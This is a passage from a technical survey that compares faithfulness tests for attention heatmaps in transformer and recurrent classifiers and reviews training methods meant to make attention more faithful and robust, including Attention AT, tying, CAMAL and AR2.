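| Chefer and colleagues' map | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0% |

Their map did best on all three measures, but it beat rollout by only 3.1 and 1.1 points in the removal tests. Its larger lead in overlap is evidence that the maps look right to people. If the network recognised a boat by the water around it, a faithful map would highlight the water and lose points on overlap.

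Chefer and colleagues got 18.0 in the first test when they used their gradient and relevance scores from the last layer only, which is still better than rollout over all layers. Combining the layers improves the result by about one point, so most of the gain over the last layer's raw weights comes from taking the class and the rest of the network into account.

### Deletion creates unusual inputs

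A photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the training data. If the network's confidence falls, the squares may have hidden evidence for the class, or the network may be responding unpredictably to the squares themselves. Removing words from text causes the same problem, because the remaining sentence may be ungrammatical or mean something else.

Sarpong and Commey explain that it is difficult to decide what it means for a feature to be "absent". Testers can replace a feature with a fixed value, average the prediction over many replacement values, or average only over values that fit the rest of the input. The two averages are the same when features are independent, but neighbouring image patches are not independent. If a tester removes one patch of a dog's fur, the values that fit are more fur, so the prediction should barely change. Replacing the same patch with black could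 change the prediction a great deal, so the two tests measure different things.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Retraining. Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from all images and trained a new network on the result, so that gaps were no longer unusual. Several maps did little better than a random ranking. But this tests how useful the pixels are for a new network, while a faithful explanation has to describe the old one.
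- Natural-looking replacements. ROAD, a later test, fills the gaps with values closer to those of real images.
- Attention masking. A transformer can leave a patch out of its attention calculations altogether, so the tester needs no replacement value. A network that always saw complete images in training may still find the shorter input unusual.
- Training with gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, to restore randomly masked tokens. Masked positions were a normal part of its training data, so a tester can mask a word without creating an unfamiliar input. The same idea should work for a classifier whose training images have random patches masked, but someone would need to check what this does to its accuracy.

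Switching off attention heads raises a similar problem, because setting a head's output to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Kadem and Zheng describe replacing the output with its average over a dataset, which reduces the problem without removing it.

### How the replacement changed the result on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much these choices matter. Their transformer classified MRI scans of single breasts as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, and compared seven kinds of map. These are deletion scores for four class-specific maps, where lower is better:

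| Map | Black patches | Lowest intensity in the image | White patches | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-SAM weights attention maps by their gradients without multiplying the maps across layers. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies features and gradients location by location.

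The best map beats a random order by 0.176 with attention masking, but by only 0.009 with black patches, which is within the uncertainty. The black value was far outside the range of the real scans. The scores with black patches are all close to one third, the average confidence of a network that guesses among three classes, so the first few patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they fell. A tester who used only black patches would have concluded that all the maps were useless.

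Poolpol and colleagues also asked why class-specific maps do better than plain attention. They removed the class information by averaging each gradient-based map over the three classes, using the gradients' absolute values. With attention masking, the deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.409 for gradient-weighted rollout and from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM. The last layer's attention scored 0.407 and ordinary rollout 0.413. The advantage of the gradient-based maps therefore seems to come from the class information, although averaging is only one way to remove it and may have damaged the Grad-CAM maps in other ways.

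Ordinary rollout was no better than last-layer attention here, although it was better in Chefer and colleagues' tests. Grad-CAM's maps were among the worst in those tests but among the best here. The name "Grad-CAM" covers two different procedures. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the classification token's attention weights in the last layer, whereas the version Poolpol and colleagues describe uses the features of the image patches. Anyone who reports a Grad-CAM map of a transformer should state which layer and which quantities it uses.

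The scan classifier was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should be faithful to a network however good the network is, but the maps could still rank differently for a better classifier. For a radiologist, the more important result is that most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans although their deletion scores differed widely, so looking at the maps would not have revealed which were more faithful.

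### An audit of maps for factory inspection

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether a map is more faithful when it uses the operations by which the network itself routes information. They trained four networks on images of semiconductor wafers, small grids that show which chips are defective, with nine classes of defect pattern. The vision transformer ViT-Tiny used rollout and the other three used Grad-CAM. They also tested RISE, which hides random parts of an image 4,000 times and averages the masks, weighted by the network's confidence each time. Finally, they repeated the test on MVTec AD, a collection of product photographs with and without defects. These are the deletion scores:

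| Network and its map | Wafers, set to zero | Wafers, blurred | Wafers, set to zero, RISE map | Product photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 |

The first column averages over three training runs and 594 test images per network, while the other columns come from one run each. In the first column, rollout looks at least twice as good as Grad-CAM. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout dropped to third place, and on the product photographs it came last. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of network, map and removal method, and that no ranking of the maps holds in general.

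Even the first column doesn't show that reading attention directly is better than using gradients. Rollout ranked 256 small patches on each wafer image, while Grad-CAM worked from Swin-Tiny's last feature map, which had only 2 × 2 locations and was too coarse to pick out a small defect. The networks also differed in accuracy and probably in confidence, and a less confident network's deletion curve starts lower. For a cleaner comparison, testers should draw several maps for the same network, as Poolpol and colleagues did.

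RISE did far better than the other maps on wafers, so all four networks depended on regions that a heatmap could show. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it also works by setting pixels to zero. On the product photographs, it beat only ViT-Tiny's rollout map, possibly because a partly blanked product still looks defective. Its scores there ranged from 0.656 to 0.938.

The Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-18 with CBAM showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, whatever the defect. The maps seemed to vary when overlaid on the wafers because the wafer images showed through. Comparing the bare maps of ten different images takes a minute and would catch this fault, as would comparing the maps with the fixed average map.

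On the product photographs, rollout had the worst deletion score, but its heatmaps overlapped most with the true defects (0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM). An inspector might reasonably prefer rollout for finding scratches, but an engineer should not rely on it to explain why the network rejected a part.

### A map trained to agree with people

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn BERT's attention weights into a heatmap, instead of choosing a formula to do so. BERT itself stays unchanged. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, 12 from the classification token to that token (one per head) and 12 in the opposite direction. It has 16 hidden units and outputs the probability that a person would mark the token as a reason for the label.

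Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the remaining one. The score is F1 for agreement with the words that people had marked:

| Map | Film sentences | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer weights | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
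| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet's choices match people's most closely on all three tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained on. But on grammatical errors, random choice beats every method except ExpNet. That test required the other methods to mark 15 tokens per sentence, while ExpNet could mark any number. The sentences are short, so the other methods may often have had to mark nearly every token, which would explain why they all score between 0.32 and 0.36. In a test of ranking alone, with no fixed number of tokens, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammar and hate speech.

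A high score here means the explanation is plausible. Mihaila defends this choice by pointing out that deletion creates unnatural sentences and that a network can make up for a missing word through other paths. Deletion tests do have these problems, but agreement with people still isn't evidence about the network. If BERT recognised hate speech by a username that no annotator marked, ExpNet would lose points for highlighting it. A moderator could use ExpNet to find the offensive part of a post quickly, but an auditor looking for unwanted shortcuts needs a different tool.

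### Why attention ranked high in a translation study

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) got a much better result for attention, but in translation instead of classification. They used eight methods to map how source words relate to translated words in a trained "teacher" network. They then built each map into the attention layers of a new "student" network and measured how well it translated, assuming that better explanations help the student more.

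The student scored 25.8 BLEU on German-to-English translation without a map. Multiplying its encoder's attention scores by the teacher's averaged attention weights raised this to 45.8. Value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's vector changes, did equally well. Integrated gradients, a popular gradient-based method, reached 35.4, and the weakest method reached 29.1. The methods ranked similarly for French and Arabic.

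These gains don't show that attention explains the teacher's decisions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues drew the maps using the correct translation and gave them to the student during testing as well, so a map could reveal information about the answer. The test also favours maps that an attention layer can easily use, and attention weights are an obvious candidate. In another experiment, a separate transformer learned to reproduce the maps, and the ones it reproduced most accurately also helped the student most.

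The result also depended on the teacher and on where in the student the map was added. With mBART, a larger teacher, attention maps scored well below value zeroing (39.0 against 51.4 when translating from German), and three of the four ways of adding them made the student slightly worse than using no map. Adding maps to the layers that connect the two languages usually lowered the score. Attention was first designed to link each translated word to its source, which translation needs but a classifier's single label does not, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to classifiers.

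### Choosing and checking a map

For a trained transformer classifier, the following procedure takes an engineer perhaps a few days:

1. Write down the question. "Why this class?" calls for a class-specific map, such as gradient-weighted rollout or Chefer and colleagues' relevance map. To test a particular suspicion, such as reliance on gender, skip the map and change that feature directly.
2. Draw two or three candidate maps for the same network, with last-layer attention as a cheap comparison. Look at the bare maps of several images to see whether they change with the input.
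3. Replace the trained parameters with random ones and discard any map that stays nearly the same.
4. Run deletion and insertion on a few hundred images that the network didn't see in training. Use attention masking and at least one other replacement, and include random orders and a fixed average map.
5. Look at the results for each class separately, and for wrong predictions as well as right ones. An average can hide a class for which the map fails.
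6. Run RISE or a similar method on a small sample if there is enough computing time. If it finds regions that matter much more than those on the chosen map, the map is missing something.
7. Publish the settings with the map: the class, the layers, the treatment of heads and skip connections, the replacement and the baseline scores.

There is no basis for calling a map faithful in general if it beats the baselines under one replacement but loses to them under another. If no map beats a random order under attention masking, it is better to show users no heatmap than one that only looks convincing.

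## Training attention to be steadier and more faithful

If no available map describes a classifier well, an engineer can train the classifier differently so that its attention weights or heatmaps become more reliable. Researchers working on text classifiers have mostly changed how a single attention layer learns. In the image methods discussed below, "attention" means a saliency map, usually of a convolutional network with no attention layer.

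### Training against changed attention scores

Adversarial training normally disturbs the input. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, disturb the attention scores instead, in the kind of recurrent classifier that Jain and Wallace had tested. Their method, Attention AT, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores $s$ before softmax, moves the scores one step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction, and adds the resulting loss to the ordinary one:

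$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \quad g = \nabla_s L(s, y), \qquad\quad L_{\text{total}} = L(s, y) + \lambda\,L(s + r,\, y)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1 and chose $\epsilon$ on validation data.

In the review "dreadful slow film", the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the layer outputs −2.24. The perturbation makes the output less negative by lowering the score of "dreadful" and raising the other two. With $\epsilon = 1$, the scores become 1.19, 1.49 and 0.32. "Slow" now has the largest weight, the output rises to −1.57, and the network must still learn to classify the review as negative.

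A network can achieve this in two ways, which have opposite implications for interpreting the attention weights. It can make the states so similar that changing the weights hardly affects the prediction, the property that led Jain and Wallace to distrust attention. Or it can make the gaps between scores so large that a step of length $\epsilon$ can't close them. Kitada and Iyatomi's example heatmaps, in which Attention AT puts most of the weight on a few words, fit the second possibility. Shuffling the attention weights of the trained networks would show which one is correct.

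Their second version, Attention iAT, is meant to sharpen the differences between words. For each word $t$ it lists the differences between that word's score and all the others, rescales the list to length 1, and builds the perturbation from the result:

$$r_t = b_t \cdot \tilde d_t, \qquad \tilde d_t = \frac{(s_t - s_k)_k}{\|(s_t - s_k)_k\|_2}, \qquad \|b\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the rescaling gives more effective perturbations by magnifying small differences, but the formula doesn't support this. Each $r_t$ is a single number, and any perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$ can be written this way by choosing $b_t = r_t\,\tilde d_t$, while no allowed $b$ gives a longer one. Unless all the scores are equal, both versions search the same set of perturbations, so they should find the same worst case. Implementation details, separate tuning of $\epsilon$ or chance could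 explain why the two versions' results differ.

Kitada and Iyatomi tested ten datasets. As a control, they also trained networks with random noise on the scores. These are six of the tasks, with F1 in per cent (accuracy for the last one) and the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients:

| Task | Ordinary | Random noise | Attention iAT | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, random noise | Correlation, Attention iAT |
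| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film sentences | 79.27 | 81.90 | 82.20 | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| Film reviews | 88.77 | 89.79 | 90.21 | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.861 |
| Baseball or hockey | 95.05 | 96.09 | 96.58 | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Business or world news | 95.27 | 96.08 | 96.19 | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.891 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.64 | 79.23 | 79.32 | 0.764 | 0.569 | 0.818 |
| Questions that need two facts | 45.10 | 80.60 | 85.40 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.710 |

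Random noise alone gives at least two thirds of the accuracy gain on every task in the table, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding an adversarial perturbation. The jump on the last task probably means that the ordinary network trained badly, since adversarial training on the word vectors also reached 79.5%. But random noise lowers the correlations on five of the six tasks, while Attention iAT raises them on all six.

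In these results, "robust" means only that performance depends little on the choice of $\epsilon$ in training. Kitada and Iyatomi varied $\epsilon$ between 0 and 30 during training and found that validation performance hardly changed, whereas larger perturbations to the word vectors made it worse. This makes $\epsilon$ easy to choose. But they used unaltered validation texts and did not test the effect of swapping synonyms, inserting sentences, or attacking the scores of a trained network.

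### Adding unlabelled text

Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed the need for labels. Their Attention VAT looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction $p$, and then penalises that change:

$$r = \underset{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r)\big)$$

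For tasks with a single text, they added five to eight times as many unlabelled sentences from a general collection as labelled texts. F1 rose from 79.27% to 83.18% on film sentences and from 88.77% to 92.48% on film reviews. Applying the same technique to the word vectors gave 83.04% and 92.21%, so an engineer can get nearly all of this gain without changing the attention scores.

The two papers report different values for one important baseline. For the ordinary network on film sentences, both give an F1 of 79.27%, but the first gives a correlation with gradients of 0.652 and the second gives 0.852. Both papers also give 0.852 for Attention AT, so the second paper's baseline figure may be a copying error. If it is correct, Attention AT did not improve the correlation on that task.

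### Agreement with gradients and with people

Kitada (2023) summarizes this work in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* and defines the goal as making several interpretation methods give the same basis for a prediction, because conflicting explanations undermine trust. This goal is reasonable, but the methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

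Part of the agreement may also be automatic. A word's influence through its own state is multiplied by that state's attention weight, so very concentrated weights also concentrate the gradients. Suppose the output is 1, 2 and 3 times as sensitive to three states. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the products are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and their correlation with the weights is −0.80. With the same sensitivities but weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the products are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.03, and the correlation is almost exactly 1. Since Attention AT tends to concentrate the weights, some of its higher correlation could come from this effect.

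For film reviews, Kitada and Iyatomi also compared the attention weights with passages that people had marked as reasons for the label. When they used the weights to select words, the F1 score for agreement with the marked words was 0.097 for the ordinary network, 0.102 at best with perturbed word vectors, and 0.128 with Attention iVAT, the virtual version of Attention iAT. A BERT model trained on marked passages reached 0.145. In a ranking test where chance is 0.5, the ordinary network scored 0.563 and Attention iVAT scored 0.651. Attention iVAT therefore made the heatmaps somewhat more plausible without training on human markings.

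Neither comparison establishes faithfulness. A deletion test would be more direct, but neither paper's evaluation includes one.

### Keeping each state close to its word

Attention weights on recurrent states are hard to interpret partly because the states resemble each other. Mohankumar and colleagues, who measured this resemblance in 2020, also trained networks to reduce it. With $h_i$ for the states and $\bar h$ for their mean, their loss is

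$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

Another version of their encoder makes each new state orthogonal to the mean of the earlier ones. The more the states differ, the more the choice of weights matters. But the states can differ without each representing its own word. For example, the state at "was" could carry the information from "waste" and still be very different from its neighbours.

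Tutek and Šnajder address this second problem. They point out that a classifier has no incentive to keep information about each word, and they tried several ways of making it do so. "Tying" penalises the distance between a state and the vector $e_i$ of the word at that position:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\delta}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - e_i\|_2^2$$

A second method hides 15% of the words at random and trains the encoder to predict them as well as the class. To see how far the trained networks relied on their weights, Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the weights and measured the loss in F1, averaged over five runs:

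| Task | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: loss after shuffling | Tying: F1 | Tying: loss after shuffling | Hidden words: F1 | Hidden words: loss after shuffling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| Business or world news | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| Film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
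| Type of anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

Both methods make the weights matter much more, but they lower F1 by up to 2.7 points. The largest losses are partly due to how F1 is calculated, since it drops to zero if a network misses every positive case, even when it gets all the negative ones right. Simply attaching a copy of the word vector to each state had little effect on most tasks, perhaps because the last layer can ignore the copy.

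The average probability that a single state gives to the predicted class also fell. With tying, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.62 for news articles. This is desirable because it means more of the neutral words stay neutral.

Tutek and Šnajder count fragility under changed attention weights in favour of interpretability, whereas Attention AT trains a network to withstand such changes. The two aims can be compatible, since a network could withstand small changes to its attention scores and still fail when its weights are shuffled. But the training could also make the network less sensitive to shuffling, so the shuffling test is worth running when Attention AT is used for its heatmaps.

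A network that fails the shuffling test needs its attention weights, but the words they highlight may still not be the ones that the prediction depends on. Tutek and Šnajder say that testing this would require texts in which the reasons for the label are marked. They also found, in preliminary runs, that ordinary encoders with more layers were even less sensitive to the weights. With three layers, shuffling lowered performance by 0.7 points on film sentences and had no effect on the sports posts. Tying still made a difference in these deeper encoders, but its effect mostly shrank as they added layers.

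### A fixed score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the states alone and add a second factor to the weighted sum. Each word $x$ in the vocabulary gets a score $u_x$ that doesn't depend on the rest of the text:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i\,u_{x_i}\,h_i$$

In the simplest version, $u_x$ is the sum of the entries in a word's vector multiplied by a single number trained for that word. The idea comes from older classifiers that are easy to interpret because they assign each word a single weight. Classification performance stayed about the same.

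The tests removed words from the text itself and ran the network again. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the words by attention weight, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, or by the product of the two. These are averages over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT, with the additive attention formula:

| Ranking | Decisions that flip when the top word goes: ordinary | With word scores | Share of words to remove before a flip: ordinary | With word scores |
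| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The plain attention weights became slightly worse at finding the single most important word, while the other two rankings became better. This can happen because the formula multiplies each attention weight by a word score. If "the" has a weight of 0.5 and a word score of 0.1, while "waste" has a weight of 0.2 and a word score of 3, their combined factors are 0.05 and 0.6. A heatmap of the weights alone would highlight "the", but rankings that use the gradient with respect to a weight can put "waste" first, because that gradient includes the word score. Heatmaps of raw weights are therefore unsuitable with this method.

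The gains were largest with encoders that combine information across words. For the third ranking, the share of words that had to be removed fell from 0.43 to 0.16 with a GRU, a recurrent encoder, and from 0.52 to 0.29 with BERT. It fell only from 0.17 to 0.15 with an encoder that processes each word separately.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better explanations. Adding word scores changes the network, and its decisions may flip more easily no matter which words are removed. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that saliency methods such as integrated gradients also needed fewer removals in most of these networks, which suggests that this happens to some extent. The same problem affects their comparison of the new ranking with three such methods. The new ranking did better in 40 of 50 cases, but the other methods were applied to the ordinary networks. Removing words from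 the inputs in random order for both kinds of network would separate the effect of better explanations from that of decisions that flip more easily.

### Training heatmaps on outlined objects

Some image datasets contain an outline of the object in every picture, known as a segmentation mask. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use these masks to train a classifier's Grad-CAM heatmap. They call the heatmap "attention" even for transformers, although their method takes it from the features of the image patches and leaves the attention weights alone. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is the heatmap's average value inside the mask and $m_{\text{out}}$ its average outside, the loss is

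$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

Computing a heatmap for each training image normally takes a separate backward pass. Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of a whole batch and take the gradient of the sum, which gives all the heatmaps in one pass. The heatmaps are exact if each score depends only on its own image. Batch normalization breaks that condition during training, so the shortcut may be approximate for networks such as ResNet.

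They trained six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, with ten splits of the data each. They compared CAMAL with "Prior", a version in which a pretrained image-and-text model supplies rough regions instead of exact masks. On the pet photographs, the overlap between heatmap and animal (shared area divided by combined area) was 67% to 80% for CAMAL and 3% to 5% for Prior. Prior is a weak baseline, because its maps must be nearly empty or mostly miss the animal. If an animal fills half the picture, even a random half of the pixels would score 33%.

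The loss trains for high overlap, so the removal and insertion tests are more informative. Averaged over all networks and datasets, the area under the removal curve was 39% lower than Prior's and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher. Both are improvements, and lower confidence alone can't explain them because it would improve the removal result but worsen the insertion result.

Two other explanations are possible. Hundal and colleagues removed pixels only by setting them to zero, and a different replacement can change the ranking of maps. The objects in these datasets are also usually in the middle of the image, as they note, so a fixed map that is bright in the centre might score well too. Comparing its score with CAMAL's would help test this.

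CAMAL had a higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of 18 comparisons, with gains of up to 12 points on the ultrasound scans. It was more accurate than Prior in only half of them. So networks whose heatmaps hardly touch the object classified about as well as networks whose heatmaps cover it, and it is doubtful that better heatmaps caused the gain in accuracy.

A penalty on the heatmap may also hide the network's use of the background, much as the penalty in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment hid the use of gender words. The late features that Grad-CAM uses contain information from a large part of the image, so the features at the object's location can include evidence from the background. To check for this, an engineer can paste the object onto new backgrounds and count how often the prediction changes. The main experiments include neither this test nor any test with corruptions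 or attacks.

### Keeping heatmaps steady under disturbance

If a disturbance moves a network's heatmap, preventing that movement might also protect the prediction. In *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation*, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2022) looked for such a connection in InceptionV3, a convolutional network. They attacked 38,245 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, using a single gradient step on each. The attack succeeded on 74.1%. Before the attack, the Grad-CAM heatmaps overlapped slightly less with the object's bounding box for images on which it succeeded (0.647) than for images that withstood it (0.701). Among the 5,857 images with an overlap below 0.5, the attack succeeded on 82.8%.

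The change in the maps was larger. When Wu and colleagues kept the ten brightest of the 64 cells in each map, the overlap between the clean and attacked versions was 0.490 after successful attacks and 0.677 after failed ones. LIME, a different explanation method, showed the same pattern. But they describe the map as support for the network's most confident class. If they drew the attacked maps for that class, a successful attack would change which class the map explains, and that alone would move the map. Maps of the original class before and after the attack would be better evidence that the change in the heatmap is related to the error.

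Their defence adds two terms to adversarial training. "Preservation" keeps the maps of clean and attacked images similar. "Rectification" blanks out the highlighted area and rewards the network for giving a very different prediction on what is left:

$$x^m = x \odot \big(1 - \text{Att}(x)\big), \qquad L_r = -\Big[D\big(f(x), f(x^m)\big) + D\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), f(x_{\text{adv}}^m)\big)\Big]$$

$\text{Att}(x)$ is 1 in the highlighted area and 0 elsewhere, and $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. The method needs no object outlines, and Wu and colleagues report better defence on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rectification is a risky way to get faithful heatmaps because it turns the deletion test into a training target. A network could learn to change its prediction whenever part of the image is blanked out, and it would then pass the test even if the heatmap was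 wrong.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, apply the idea of steady maps to common corruptions. They keep a frozen copy of a trained convolutional network as a reference and adjust a second copy. With $x$ for a clean image, $x'$ for its corrupted version and $M_c$ for the heatmap of class $c$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_c \Big[\text{MSE}\big(M_c(x), M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(M_c(x'), M_c^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

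where MSE is the mean squared error and the sum covers the classes that the network considers most likely. This step alternates with ordinary training on clean and corrupted images. These are the mean corruption errors, where lower is better:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| AR2 without the heatmap step | 82.0 | 69.2 | – |
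| AugMix, which mixes random image changes | 42.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

AR2's comparison with AugMix is unfair. AR2 trains a separate network on each of the 15 corruptions at medium severity and tests it on that same corruption, while AugMix uses one network for all 15. The standard test forbids training on its corruptions, so AR2's figures shouldn't be ranked with the others. They are relevant when the corruption is known in advance, such as motion blur from a particular camera. Training for one corruption worsened 7 of 210 results on other corruptions on CIFAR-10 and about a third on ImageNet, though only by 0.84 points on average.

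The second row is the better control, and comparison with it strongly supports the heatmap step. It is strange, though, that training on corrupted images alone helps so little. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the control received as many total updates as AR2.

Even if the step works, location may have little to do with it. In these networks, the score of a class is the average of its heatmap plus a constant:

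$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j)$$

Matching two heatmaps also matches their averages. Unless Zhang and colleagues rescale the maps first, the loss therefore also pulls the corrupted image's class scores towards those of the clean image, which is a sensible way to improve accuracy even without heatmaps. Training a version that matches only the averages would show what matching the spatial pattern adds.

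Steadiness doesn't make a heatmap faithful either. The CBAM network in Jia and colleagues' factory test produced very steady heatmaps, with nearly the same blob in the corner for every wafer. Zhang and colleagues show example heatmaps that stay on the object when the image is corrupted, but they don't test whether the highlighted areas determine the prediction.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they require and in which claims their tests can support:

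| Method | Extra material | Effect on clean performance | Test of the explanation | Test on disturbed inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention AT and iAT | None | Small gains on most tasks, mostly matched by random noise | Agreement with gradients | None |
| Attention VAT and iVAT | Unlabelled text | Gains of up to 4 points on single texts | Agreement with gradients and people | None |
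| Tying, hidden words | None | Between −2.7 and +0.6 points | Shuffled weights | None |
| Word scores | None | About the same | Removing words | None |
| CAMAL | Object outlines | Higher in 16 of 18 comparisons | Overlap, removal and insertion | None |
| AR2 | Images with the expected corruption | At most 0.6 points more error on ImageNet | Example maps | Corruptions used in training |

For a recurrent text classifier, tying is a good first choice because it needs no labels and adds only one term to the loss. Word scores are a better fit for BERT, as long as the heatmap shows the product of weight and gradient. In both cases, the engineer should compare the new network with the old one by removing words, using removal in random order as the baseline for each network. For images, CAMAL is worth trying if the outlines already exist, but if the network must ignore the background, the engineer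 should test it with changed backgrounds before relying on its heatmaps.

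## Whether robustness and interpretability improve together

Methods such as AR2, which train a network to keep its heatmaps steady, are based on the assumption that robustness and interpretability are linked. Some people go further and expect one attention mechanism to improve both. They argue that a network that recognises boats by their hulls should be harder to fool than one that relies on the texture of the water, and that its heatmaps should be easier to read because they highlight the boat. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues more generally that robust models should be closer to human vision and therefore more interpretable.

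For the argument to work, several things have to be true:

- Robust networks rely on the features that people would use.
- The map faithfully shows what the network relies on. The gender-hiding classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues show that a sensible-looking map may not.
- The attention layer produces both gains, and not the training method or some other part of the network.
- People who see a readable map judge the network's predictions better.

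### Gradients that people can read

Most of the evidence that robustness and interpretability improve together concerns gradients. Suppose someone changes the pixels of an image step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary convolutional network, the result usually looks like a grainy copy of the original, whereas with an adversarially trained network it starts to look like the chosen class. For example, a beaver's head appeared when researchers attacked S3TA. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same effect under randomized smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), so it isn't limited to adversarial training.

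However, a network can have readable gradients without being very robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports such gradients in networks trained with a small perturbation budget. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones but did not have high adversarial robustness.

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) used readable perturbations to explain classifiers' decisions. They used ResNets without attention layers and trained them to have small gradients. Smaller gradients mean that a perturbation of a given size changes the output less, by a linear argument like that of Goodfellow and colleagues.

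The explanation for a class is the image altered to raise that class's score, with a fixed limit on the size of the change. For a photograph of a sandwich, the explanation for "donut" added a hole to the bun, and the explanation for "horse" added legs.

Woods and colleagues measure robustness by plotting a network's accuracy against attack size and taking the area between that curve and the accuracy of a naive guess. If accuracy falls in a straight line from $A$ to the guessing level $G$ at attack size $S$, the area is $\tfrac{1}{2}S(A-G)$. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy began at 68.4% and reached the guessing level at an attack size of about 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the difference between a black and a white image. This gives an area of about 0.020. An adversarially trained network began at 90.9% and reached the guessing level at about 0.03, for an area of 0.012. The network of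 Woods and colleagues has the better score, but it is less accurate for every attack smaller than about 0.013.

Woods and colleagues found that the robustness score did not indicate how good the explanations were. For example, a network may learn what cars and trucks have in common and separate both more clearly from animals. An attacker can still make the network classify a car as a truck as easily as before, so the score for those images stays the same even though the features have improved.

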